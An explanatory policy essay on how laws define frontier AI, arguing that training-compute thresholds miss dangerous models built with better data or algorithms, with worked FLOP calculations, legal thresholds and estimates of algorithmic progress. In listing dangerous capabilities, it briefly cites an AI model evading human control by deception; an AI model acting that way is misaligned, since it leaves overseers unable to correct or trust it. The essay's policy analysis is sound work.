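# Defining frontier AI by more than training compute: data, algorithms and capability

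## How frontier AI is defined today

Frontier AI is a policy term for the most advanced general-purpose AI models, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Governments that want to place special duties on these models, such as safety testing or incident reporting, must first decide which models, training runs or companies the duties apply to. Legislators have mostly applied them to models whose training used more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations, as counted by the developer.

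Legislators use training compute as a proxy for what worries them, which is dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could contribute to severe harm to public safety, such as substantial help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. Such abilities seemed most likely to appear first in very large training runs. But a developer with better data, a better algorithm or a stronger model to learn from may reach the same ability with far less compute, and the model can then fall outside a rule based on compute.

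### Training a model and counting the compute

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It learns from text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. In this stage, the model predicts each next token in a broad collection of text and code, and the developer adjusts the parameters after every batch to reduce its errors. The result is a foundation model, which people can adapt to many tasks.

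Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Engineers estimate the figure for pre-training with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working backward to find how much each parameter contributed to the error takes roughly twice as many operations, which adds another 4.

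Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a little under two-thirds of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and about a sixteenth of the 10^26 that several American states use. To reach 10^26 on the same text, the model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters.

The formula is an approximation. It omits some computation that grows with the length of the passages a model reads at once, and if a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N should include only those. A bigger limitation for anyone drafting a law is that very different models can have the same total. A model with 175 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens also comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but there is no reason to expect the two to perform alike. The total also stays the same if the developer replaces carelessly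 scraped web text with well-chosen text of the same length.

Post-training is all the training that follows the first large pass. It includes fine-tuning on smaller, selected sets of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good answers. Companies use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse certain requests and reason through long problems. It can change a model's abilities considerably with very little compute. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/1,500 of the compute used in the original run. Reinforcement learning can take far more compute because the model has to generate every attempt, which 6ND does not count.

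Compute became the legal yardstick largely because of scaling laws, which researchers found by training models of many sizes. These laws describe how a model's loss, its error at its training task, falls smoothly and predictably as parameters, data and compute grow. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) reviewed this literature in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by two dozen authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. They concluded that more training compute has reliably brought better performance on many tasks. But they cautioned that the loss is an unreliable guide to how well a model will do at any particular task, and that some abilities have arrived quite suddenly with scale, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Other researchers dispute that these abilities arrive suddenly and attribute the apparent jumps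 to all-or-nothing scoring.

Learning what a finished model can do requires testing it. A capability evaluation may be an automated benchmark with a fixed set of questions, or a red-teaming exercise in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Even a thorough evaluation covers only a sample of the model's behavior. Anderljung and colleagues call it nearly impossible to test a foundation model exhaustively, and point out that users keep finding new abilities after release, in one case simply by asking a model to reason step by step. Evaluations also come late, because they can only be run once the model exists.

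### The thresholds in law

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore classes it as a model with "systemic risk". That figure is still in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*). California's act took effect in January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027 (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). Illinois's takes effect on 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). South Korea's science ministry also chose 10^26 FLOP, for what its rules call high-performance AI (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026).

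Anderljung and colleagues offered the American figure, 10^26 operations, in 2023 as an example of a simple threshold, and calculated that this much compute would then cost around $100 million or more. President Biden's executive order of the same year, since rescinded, used it as the threshold for some obligations. According to Mondaq, only a handful of models exceed it in 2026, but analysts project that about 30 will by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A more recent executive order, from the Trump administration, sets up a voluntary regime for "frontier models" but names no figure, leaving that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

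The European threshold is under more pressure because it is ten times lower. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update urged by experts and EU governments. Article 51 allows the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

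### Two meanings of "frontier"

Revising a threshold is hard without agreement on what it is supposed to pick out, and the literature has two answers.

Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples are helping a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control by deception. The definition includes models that only "could" have such capabilities because many of the precautions they propose apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They concede that they do not know where the threshold for "sufficiently dangerous" is.

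Some of the paper's authors preferred a different definition, which the paper includes among its uncertainties. They would define frontier AI development as development that aims at novel and broad capabilities beyond those of existing models. A definition based on danger requires someone to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before anyone can tell whether the rule covers it, and that judgement may be hard to make. It is easier to establish whether a developer is trying to go beyond existing systems. The paper suggests that one way to do this is to check whether a model uses more training compute than any system already deployed.

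Toner and Fist, who wrote up a series of expert workshops held by two Washington think tanks in 2023, drew the same distinction and favored the cutting edge. They thought it the more feasible basis for regulation, because the most advanced general-purpose models are the most uncertain and governments need to see how they are developing. They also noted that the cutting edge can be defined thinly, to include only models of unprecedented capability or scale, or more thickly, to include some that trail slightly behind. Shevlane and colleagues use a thick definition, which Anderljung and colleagues quote. It covers models that come close to or exceed the average capability of the most capable existing models and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities.

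Over time, the two definitions come to cover different models. Suppose a model is the best in the world at release and can give real help to someone building a weapon. Two years later, a dozen models surpass it. Under the cutting-edge definition it is no longer frontier AI, although it can give exactly as much help as before. Under the danger-based definition it stays in scope, along with every later model of equal ability, until society's defences improve enough to blunt the threat. Toner and Fist noted that this departs from ordinary usage, since "frontier AI" would come to include models far behind the state of the art. But they granted that the possibility of severe risk is the reason for regulating in the first place.

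In 2023 it made little practical difference whether frontier AI was defined by dangerous capabilities or by being state of the art. Anderljung and colleagues judged that no broadly capable model yet had dangerous capabilities, as they defined them. If they were right, the first dangerous model would also be a new state-of-the-art model. Since state-of-the-art models came from very large training runs, a single compute threshold could identify models under both definitions. This reasoning stops holding once the first dangerous model exists, because a developer can then produce another by catching up, without advancing the state of the art.

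The laws reflect both meanings of frontier AI, as dangerous AI and as state-of-the-art AI. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is motivated by danger, and describes a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But it defines a frontier model only by its compute and generality. The European text names its category after a risk, while its instruction for revising the threshold refers to the state of the art. A regulator following that instruction would raise the threshold as the leading models grow, and each increase would release some older or smaller models from the presumption whether or not they had become any safer.

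### Dangerous models behind the state of the art

A 2022 experiment shows that an AI system can be dangerous without being near the frontier of general AI. Urbina and colleagues, in work described by Anderljung and colleagues, used a narrow drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that the researchers predicted would be as deadly or deadlier. The system could not hold a conversation or write code, and it would not have ranked near the leading models of its day on any measure of broad capability.

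The example has limits, because the toxicity of the new molecules was only predicted and turning a list of molecules into a weapon would take further work. Anderljung and colleagues also deliberately exclude such narrow systems from their definition. They think more targeted law fits better, because someone who builds a model to maximise toxicity intends the harm or can foresee it. The one exception is a foundation model that someone could fine-tune into a severe danger in a narrow field, which they still count as frontier AI.

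The same gap appears among general-purpose models as developers reproduce and improve on earlier results. Suppose evaluators find that a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP gives serious help with a biological weapon, and training methods then improve until half the compute yields the same result. The next developer can build a model with the same dangerous ability using 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American state threshold, after the leading laboratories have moved on to stronger models. These figures are hypothetical, but Anderljung and colleagues observed in 2023 that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. OpenFold, an openly released protein model, matched the ability of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 with much less training data about two years after AlphaFold 2 was announced.

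AlphaFold 2 also illustrates the opposite case, a model at the state of the art in its field that poses no severe danger. When DeepMind announced it in November 2020, it was the first computational method that could regularly predict protein structures to atomic accuracy, even where scientists knew of no similar structure. Judged by novelty, it was as much a frontier model as any other at the time. Toner and Fist list it among the narrow models that are awkward for regulators, but they attribute the serious risk to "an advanced form" of such a model, not to the version DeepMind built. The best music generator in the world would be a similar example with no connection to biology.

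These two errors have different consequences. If a rule covers a large but harmless model, its developer bears some expense and delay, which burden a small firm or a university more than a large company. Anderljung and colleagues expect any workable definition to cover too many models, so they want clear exemptions for those with no reasonable chance of being dangerous. If a rule leaves out a dangerous model, nobody has to test it before release, and the public may learn of the danger from its use.

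Compute is still a reasonable place to start. Toner and Fist argue that it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, and that it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a high threshold also automatically exempts small developers. But they doubt that compute should be the only criterion, because new methods may use less of it and strict requirements above a fixed threshold encourage creative accounting. They compare this to the US rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

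Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the scope of frontier AI should in time take account of features other than compute, because high-quality data and new algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance. They added that once regulators know of some systems with dangerous capabilities, they should be able to identify training runs likely to produce the same capabilities without reaching the state of the art. They did not explain how, and they acknowledged that no rigorous method yet existed for telling in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous and that their own definition was too imprecise for a statute. A legislator who wants to cover a small training run with unusually good data, or a model that has learned from a stronger one, still needs a measure other than the number of operations.

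## Deciding what the scope must catch and which measures qualify

The scope of a frontier AI law can wrongly cover harmless models (over-inclusion) or miss dangerous ones (under-inclusion). No measure available today avoids both errors, so drafters have to decide how much of each to tolerate. It helps to know who bears the consequences of each error when making that decision.

### Who pays for each error

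When a rule covers a harmless model, it burdens the developer. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that it also burdens officials if they want to check companies' reports properly. A fixed threshold covers more models each year. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article published after President Trump revoked the Biden order, only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but over 200 did by the time the article was written.

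Anderljung and colleagues list drawbacks of regulation that affect more than the companies in scope. Regulation can slow useful innovation and concentrate the market in the firms that obtain licences. It gives officials power that they may abuse or industry may capture, and developers may move to countries with lighter rules. Most of these problems probably grow with the number of models a rule covers.

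A dangerous model that the rule misses mostly harms people who had no part in building it. It also disadvantages other developers, since a company that complies may have to compete with an equally capable model whose maker spent nothing on testing. Serious harm could also provoke a backlash, which Anderljung and colleagues list among the things that slow innovation.

Over-inclusion is more tolerable when the rule's requirements cost less. Suppose that a dangerous model will cause $1 billion of damage, and that a $1 million examination has an even chance of preventing it. Examining a model is then worth the money if the model has more than a 1 in 500 chance of being dangerous. If the rule instead requires security measures that cost $100 million and are equally likely to work, that chance must exceed 1 in 5. These figures are invented and leave out who bears the loss, but they show why Heim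 and Koessler want crude measures of risk to trigger only cheap and provisional duties.

Heim and Koessler also describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off between missing risky models and burdening the developers of harmless ones. In mid-2024, a threshold of 10^26 operations or more would have been above the largest known models, but might have missed a risky one. A threshold of 10^24 would have left a wide margin of safety, but burdened many developers whose models later proved harmless. The European threshold of 10^25 lay between them, at the level of the leading models at the time.

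### What a usable definition needs

Anderljung and colleagues adopt a checklist for legal definitions from earlier scholarship. Besides avoiding both errors, a definition should be precise, so that people can clearly establish whether a case falls under it, and practicable, so that doing so takes little effort. People without expert knowledge should be able to apply it, at least in principle. It should also be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. Anderljung and colleagues add a requirement specific to AI, that developers and regulators should be able to tell whether a planned model will be in scope before anyone trains it.

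They add it because a law may regulate how companies develop models as well as how they release them. Some precautions are useful only if they are in place early. Heim and Koessler give the example of cybersecurity during a large training run, when someone might steal the model. A rule that applies only after testers have examined the finished model comes too late to require this cybersecurity.

A drafter who accepts this requirement has to define the scope by what goes into training, because the capabilities do not exist yet. Anderljung and colleagues name data, algorithms and compute as suitable features. The requirement gives no reason to prefer compute to the other two, because a developer chooses its dataset and training method before the run begins, just as it budgets for chips, and the exact number of operations is certain only at the end.

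The other requirements conflict with one another. A number in a statute is precise and easy to apply, but it goes out of date. An expert regulator could instead keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it as technology and society change. Anderljung and colleagues see a risk of "regulatory creep", where officials gradually widen the list until it overburdens developers. A legislature could limit this by naming factors that the regulator must weigh, such as the scale and probability of the harm a capability would add, though they expect such estimates to be very difficult and contentious. Even a good list would not settle which planned models might turn out to have those capabilities.

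Definitions of frontier AI already take some account of data. A foundation model is by definition trained on broad data, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest calling data broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. Common Crawl, a very large public collection of web pages, would pass this test, but weather records would not. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that the wording is exact enough for regulation, although judges and regulators often apply vague terms. A developer could also meet the test with very good or very bad text, because breadth has little to do with quality.

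### The comparison with a known-safe model

A rule can set its scope without a numerical threshold by comparing new models with one that has passed its tests. If evaluators have shown that model A lacks dangerous capabilities, the reasoning goes, then a model that should perform worse than A can be expected to lack them too, and the rule can exempt it. Anderljung and colleagues see it as an advantage that the exemption would keep up with new results and expand as regulators learned more about which models are harmless.

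They also explain how it can fail, and their explanation is the central argument for looking at data and algorithms. Model A may exceed model B in compute and in the size of its dataset, while B has a more efficient algorithm or a better dataset. B may then be the stronger model. Suppose A used 10^26 FLOP and B used 4 × 10^25. If B's algorithm gets three times as much out of each operation, and its better data adds another half, then B should perform like a model built by A's methods with

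4 × 10^25 × 3 × 1.5 = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

A regulator who looked only at compute would exempt B because it used less than half as much as A, even though its effective compute is nearly twice A's. Multiplying the two gains is a simplification because it treats them as independent and assumes that they improve every ability equally.

That second assumption is doubtful, and the whole comparison is difficult because "weaker than A" treats capability as a single scale. A developer could replace a tenth of its web text with detailed laboratory protocols and get a model that scores slightly lower than A on general benchmarks but gives better help with a pathogen, which is the capability the law is concerned with.

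It is also hard to say which differences are trivial. Swapping some web pages for others of the same kind presumably makes a trivial difference. Changes to a method are harder to judge, because a modest gain matters a great deal if it carries a system past the level of concern. In 2024, researchers added Wu's method, a theorem-proving procedure that needs no training, to AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for geometry problems. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay from that year, reports that the score rose from 25 to 27 out of 30 on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. That took the system from just below the human gold medallists to above them.

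The developer is in the best position to know whether a change is trivial, because it can compare old and new methods on small models before committing to a large run. However, it also has an interest in calling every change trivial. The regulator doesn't share that interest, but it would need details of the data and method that Anderljung and colleagues expect to be highly sensitive and hard to interpret.

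A law could deal with this by presuming that every change matters until the developer shows otherwise. The EU's AI Act already places a similar burden on providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, who may try to show that their model poses no systemic risk. But almost every new model differs from its predecessors in both data and method, so in a comparison with model A the presumption would apply to almost all of them, and small developers would gain very little from the exemption.

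Anderljung and colleagues want to spare small and academic developers from this, so they suggest initially exempting all models below, say, 10^26 FLOP, which would include Model B. They justify the exemption on the grounds that such developers contribute very little to overall risk. That was a fair judgement in 2023, but the exemption repeats the error that comparing A and B reveals.

The finding that A is safe could also be wrong. Heim and Koessler stress how difficult it is to prove that a model lacks a capability. They also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model that passes its tests today may therefore fail them after someone improves it. They say regulators could leave a buffer of about a factor of ten for such improvements when setting compute thresholds. An exemption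 based on comparison with A would need a similar margin.

Nor does the comparison with A give a regulator any means of measuring the difference that better data or a better algorithm makes.

### How the candidate measures compare

Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible measures against the features they consider useful in regulation. These are the ratings for the six that matter most here.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before training | External verifiability | Correlation with cost |
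|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training algorithm | Low | Low | Low to medium | Yes | Medium | Low to medium |
| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to high | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
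| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date or model. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation for now, mainly because there is no agreed way to measure the gain.

Compute gets a medium rating for its correlation with risk, the same as data and below loss, evaluations and effective compute. Its advantage lies in the other columns, so the paper's case for compute thresholds rests on convenience at least as much as on accuracy. The ratings are also judgements rather than measurements. The authors call them a first pass and say many of the points need further empirical work.

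The low rating for algorithms looks odd beside the example of A and B. Heim and Koessler give it because, empirically, architecture and training method have affected capabilities much less than compute has. That seems reasonable for models of the same generation, whose developers have mostly read the same papers, but less so over several years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a developer who starts eighteen months after A could match it with a quarter of the compute. Elsewhere in their paper, Heim and Koessler treat such gains as a reason to consider lowering thresholds.

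The rating for data needs the most care because its medium score for ease of measurement seems to average two different things, the ease of measuring quantity and the difficulty of measuring quality. Anyone with access to a dataset can count its tokens or bytes, but Heim and Koessler report that quality has no objective or standardised measure. Quality affects capabilities along several dimensions, including how dense and varied the information is. It also interacts with quantity, since more text helps little if it is poor, and a small amount of very good text can substitute for a large amount of ordinary text.

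Heim and Koessler add that compute already reflects the amount of data if developers split their compute between parameters and tokens as efficiently as possible. In the formula C = 6 × N × D, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the efficient ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N gives C = 120 × N², so compute alone determines both model size and the amount of text. At that ratio, a run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP would train a model with about 229 billion parameters on about 4.6 trillion tokens.

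Developers do not always follow that ratio. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens uses the same 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but inferring the amount of training data from compute would understate it by more than a factor of three. Companies have good reason to train a smaller model on more data, because it costs less to run once customers are using it. The formula also has no term for data quality in any of its versions.

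### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should be used to decide which models get a closer look, but generally not what their developers must do afterwards. A first filter has to work early and cheaply, and cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer has used without seeing its data or code. A developer whose methods stay the same cannot get under the threshold without giving up some capability. The cost of compute also tends to keep small developers below the threshold, though less so at the European figure of 10^25 operations. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the chips for a run of that size cost about $7 million, compared with $70 million for 10^26.

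Other fields use crude filters in the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create. The number of users is a poor measure of how harmful a platform is, but the regulator can use it to decide where to start.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that, after the filter, capability tests should be the main trigger for additional safety measures, because capabilities are a better proxy for risk than compute is. In theory, estimating the risk directly would be better. American aviation rules, for example, hold that failures which would prevent a safe landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can estimate the risks of an AI model with anything like that confidence, so Koessler et al. want risk estimates to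 inform decisions for now, but not to determine them.

This division of labor corrects only one of the two errors, because later tests can release a harmless model that the filter caught but are never run on a dangerous model that it missed. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, but reply that other kinds of regulation partly deal with them. That reply is fairly convincing for specialised tools but weaker for a general-purpose model like B, which would escape a compute threshold only because its developer had better data or a better method.

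Heim and Koessler directly answer Sara Hooker's 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. As they summarise her position, she doubts that compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Hooker was also among the two dozen authors listed on the 2023 white paper that offered 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold, though being listed did not imply agreement with every claim. Heim and Koessler grant that she identifies relevant challenges, and they cite her when they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. But they argue that she misjudges the purpose of a threshold and misdescribes the laws that contain one. Both sides therefore see compute as an imperfect proxy, and they differ mainly on whether it is good enough to decide who must report.

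*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* disputes the claim that compute is hard to circumvent. Banks generally want to grow, so a rule that applies above a certain size works against what they want. AI developers already try to reduce compute because it is an expense, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. The essay's main example is a model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size and parameters are not the same as compute. Heim and Koessler would call this natural progress, not circumvention. That distinction matters for judging a developer's conduct, but a dangerous model below the threshold is equally dangerous either way.

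The essay also argues that legislators face a dilemma. If they keep raising the threshold, it will apply only to the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones reach the same capabilities unobserved. If they leave it alone, it will come to cover much of the industry. The American states have so far left theirs at 10^26, and analysts project a steep rise in the number of models above that figure, which fits the second prediction. The author would still allow reporting requirements at the compute levels of the leading models, which is close to the use of thresholds that Heim and Koessler recommend.

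*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) suggests that pre-training may stop being the main source of progress. Writing in early 2025, Caputo cited press reports that the leading companies were disappointed with their latest large training runs. He also noted that the supply of text was limited, with one estimate putting the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens when leading models used around 15 trillion. Companies were turning to "reasoning" models, which use more compute while answering a question. He argued that if pre-training reached a ceiling, many more companies could catch up with the leaders, and regulators would lose the short list of developers they implicitly rely on.

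Caputo presented this as one of several futures, and the figures on text do not imply an immediate halt. By those figures, datasets could grow to twenty times their size at the time. If developers increase parameters and data at the same rate, that means 400 times the compute, or a little over four years of growth at the fourfold annual rate that Heim and Koessler report. Good text will run out sooner than text in general. The projected growth in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP also suggests that developers expect to keep building larger models, although they may reach that total partly through compute used after pre-training.

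*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that algorithmic innovation could sharply reduce the compute an advanced model needs, and that small models with specialised training data may pose significant risks. It still considers compute one of the best measures available, provided that it is used to trigger scrutiny and that the law provides a way to update the threshold. It also argues that the choice of measure should depend on the policy's purpose. A compute threshold suits a law about unexpected abilities in the largest models better than a law about narrow but dangerous abilities.

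Caputo thinks that certain amounts or sensitive kinds of data could trigger reporting and evaluation, at least where a risky capability depends on specialised sources. But he advises against regulating algorithmic ideas in all but extremely narrow and dangerous domains, because it would stifle research, invite abuse and probably fail. He objects mainly to restricting the spread of ideas, however, and a rule on scope could require a developer to disclose that it is using a much more efficient method while leaving everyone free to publish and adopt it. He also doubts that officials would know which ideas matter, and this applies to a disclosure rule too. They would have little time to find out, since DeepSeek replicated OpenAI's first reasoning model within a few months, with little public information about how it worked.

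## Adjusting a compute threshold for better algorithms

A legislature can keep compute as its first filter and lower the threshold as algorithms improve, so that the rule still covers models of the same ability. The calculation is simple, but published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to as much as sixtyfold a year, and the estimate the legislature uses determines which developers the rule covers.

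### The adjusted threshold

The adjustment uses effective compute, which credits a run with the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Let C be the compute that a developer actually uses, and g the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year. A run that takes place t years after the reference date then has an effective compute of

E = C × g^t

If T0 was the right threshold at the reference date, the rule should cover every later run for which E is at least T0. That means C × g^t ≥ T0, and dividing by g^t gives the threshold for year t in ordinary operations:

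T(t) = T0 / g^t

The table applies this to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The costs are scaled down from Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of about $70 million for the chips in a run of that size.

| Yearly gain (g) | Threshold after one year | Threshold after three years | Chip cost of a run at the three-year threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no adjustment) | 10^26 | 10^26 | $70 million |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $2.6 million |
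| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $320,000 |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | $17,000 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | $320 |

After three years at an annual gain of 3, the rule would cover the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the same text takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the rule would cover it at a gain of 6 but not at 3. At a gain of 16, it would also cover a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The chips for that run would cost about $60,000, which a university group could afford.

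Errors in g compound over time, so estimates of 3 and 16 give thresholds that differ by a factor of about 5 after one year and about 150 after three. This is a good reason not to fix a rate in a statute for long. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating.

The rule should also apply the threshold that was in force when the developer trained the model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP and the methods of the time. If a law lowered its threshold to 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP to account for better methods and applied it to every model still in use, it would cover GPT-3, even though OpenAI trained it before those methods were found.

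### DeepSeek-V3 and the European threshold

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses it as a real-world example in discussing whether capabilities can advance while compute stays fixed. DeepSeek's technical report gives the model 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Counting only the active parameters, pre-training took about

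6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Meta had released Llama 3.1 five months earlier. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of DeepSeek-V3 beat the base version of Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between the two models' training compute, so the presumption of systemic risk covers the Llama model but not DeepSeek-V3.

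If the EU had begun lowering its threshold by formula in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the Act, a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency would have brought it to 3.33 × 10^24 FLOP a year later. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.29 × 10^24, would have fallen below it by just over 1 percent, which is less than the error in the 6ND formula for estimating training compute. A sixfold gain would have brought the threshold to 1.7 × 10^24, and the model would have been well above it.

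The comparison with Llama cannot show which value of g is right, because the two companies made different choices about architecture and data, and DeepSeek ran the tests itself. A tenfold difference between two models is also weak evidence of the pace of the whole field, because Meta may have used its compute less well than it could have.

### Estimating the yearly gain

Nobody can observe the efficiency of algorithms directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method to the way economists estimate technical progress, as the growth in output that extra labor and capital do not explain. Researchers take a measure of capability, K, and assume that

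K = A × C

where C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. They then calculate A as K / C and follow it over time. Whatever raised capability without raising compute ends up in A, and that includes better data.

The standard reference is a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises its finding as a fall of about 3× a year in the pre-training compute needed for a given capability. Ho's data ran from 2012 to 2023, so they mostly predate the reasoning models that now lead the field. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a similar figure, a doubling every nine months, which amounts to a g of 2.5.

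*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates gains in efficiency that are higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare a recent model with an old one. The paper uses models that had taken more than one test to link the tests, places all models and benchmarks on a single scale, and estimates the gains from that scale.

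The largest estimate, from MIRI, is of catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a level of capability that some model has already reached. A line fitted through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used the least compute for their capability when they appeared gives a fall of roughly 16× to 60× a year, including gains from post-training. Catch-up progress is the right measure for a law concerned with danger because it shows how soon a smaller training run can produce an ability that regulators already worry about.

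The estimate is probably too high. In a LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter looked at the slopes for particular levels of capability, which implied that the compute needed fell by 16× to 26× a year. The commenter found these rates reasonable, if slightly high, for reaching a given benchmark score, but thought they overstated catch-up progress. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and test questions can leak into training data. Either would let a small model match a large one's score without matching its ability.

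Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It also warns that the estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change a result by nearly a factor of ten. In the formula, a tenfold error in g would make the threshold wrong by a factor of a thousand after three years.

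Epoch AI adds that most of the progress may have come from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misnomer. The formula works the same whatever the source of g, but a regulator who wanted to know whether a particular developer was ahead of the trend would have to look at its dataset as well as its code.

### Whether small runs gain as much as large ones

The formula divides every threshold by the same g^t, which assumes that a better algorithm helps a small run as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence against this. Two of the largest gains it identifies grew with scale. One came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence, with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The other came from changing how developers divide compute between parameters and data, which led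 to the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who kept scaling up with the leaders gained a total factor in the tens of thousands, while builders of smaller models gained much less, at a rate closer to that of hardware improvements.

Epoch AI's article discussing DeepSeek-V3 and how fast algorithms can advance capabilities gives a similar contrast. It credits the transformer with a gain of 10× to 50× at large scale, but finds no training gain from multi-query attention, a modification that makes a trained model more efficient to run.

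*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that the simple model K = A × C is wrong, and offers an extreme alternative:

K = min(A, C) × C

Under this formula, a better algorithm helps only until A reaches C. Suppose a dangerous capability corresponds to K = 1,000,000 in arbitrary units. With A = 100, a developer needs C = 10,000. If A rises to 1,000, the compute needed falls to 1,000. Raising A to 10,000 doesn't lower it further, because C is now the smaller of the two numbers and K is C squared. The original formula would have put the threshold at 100.

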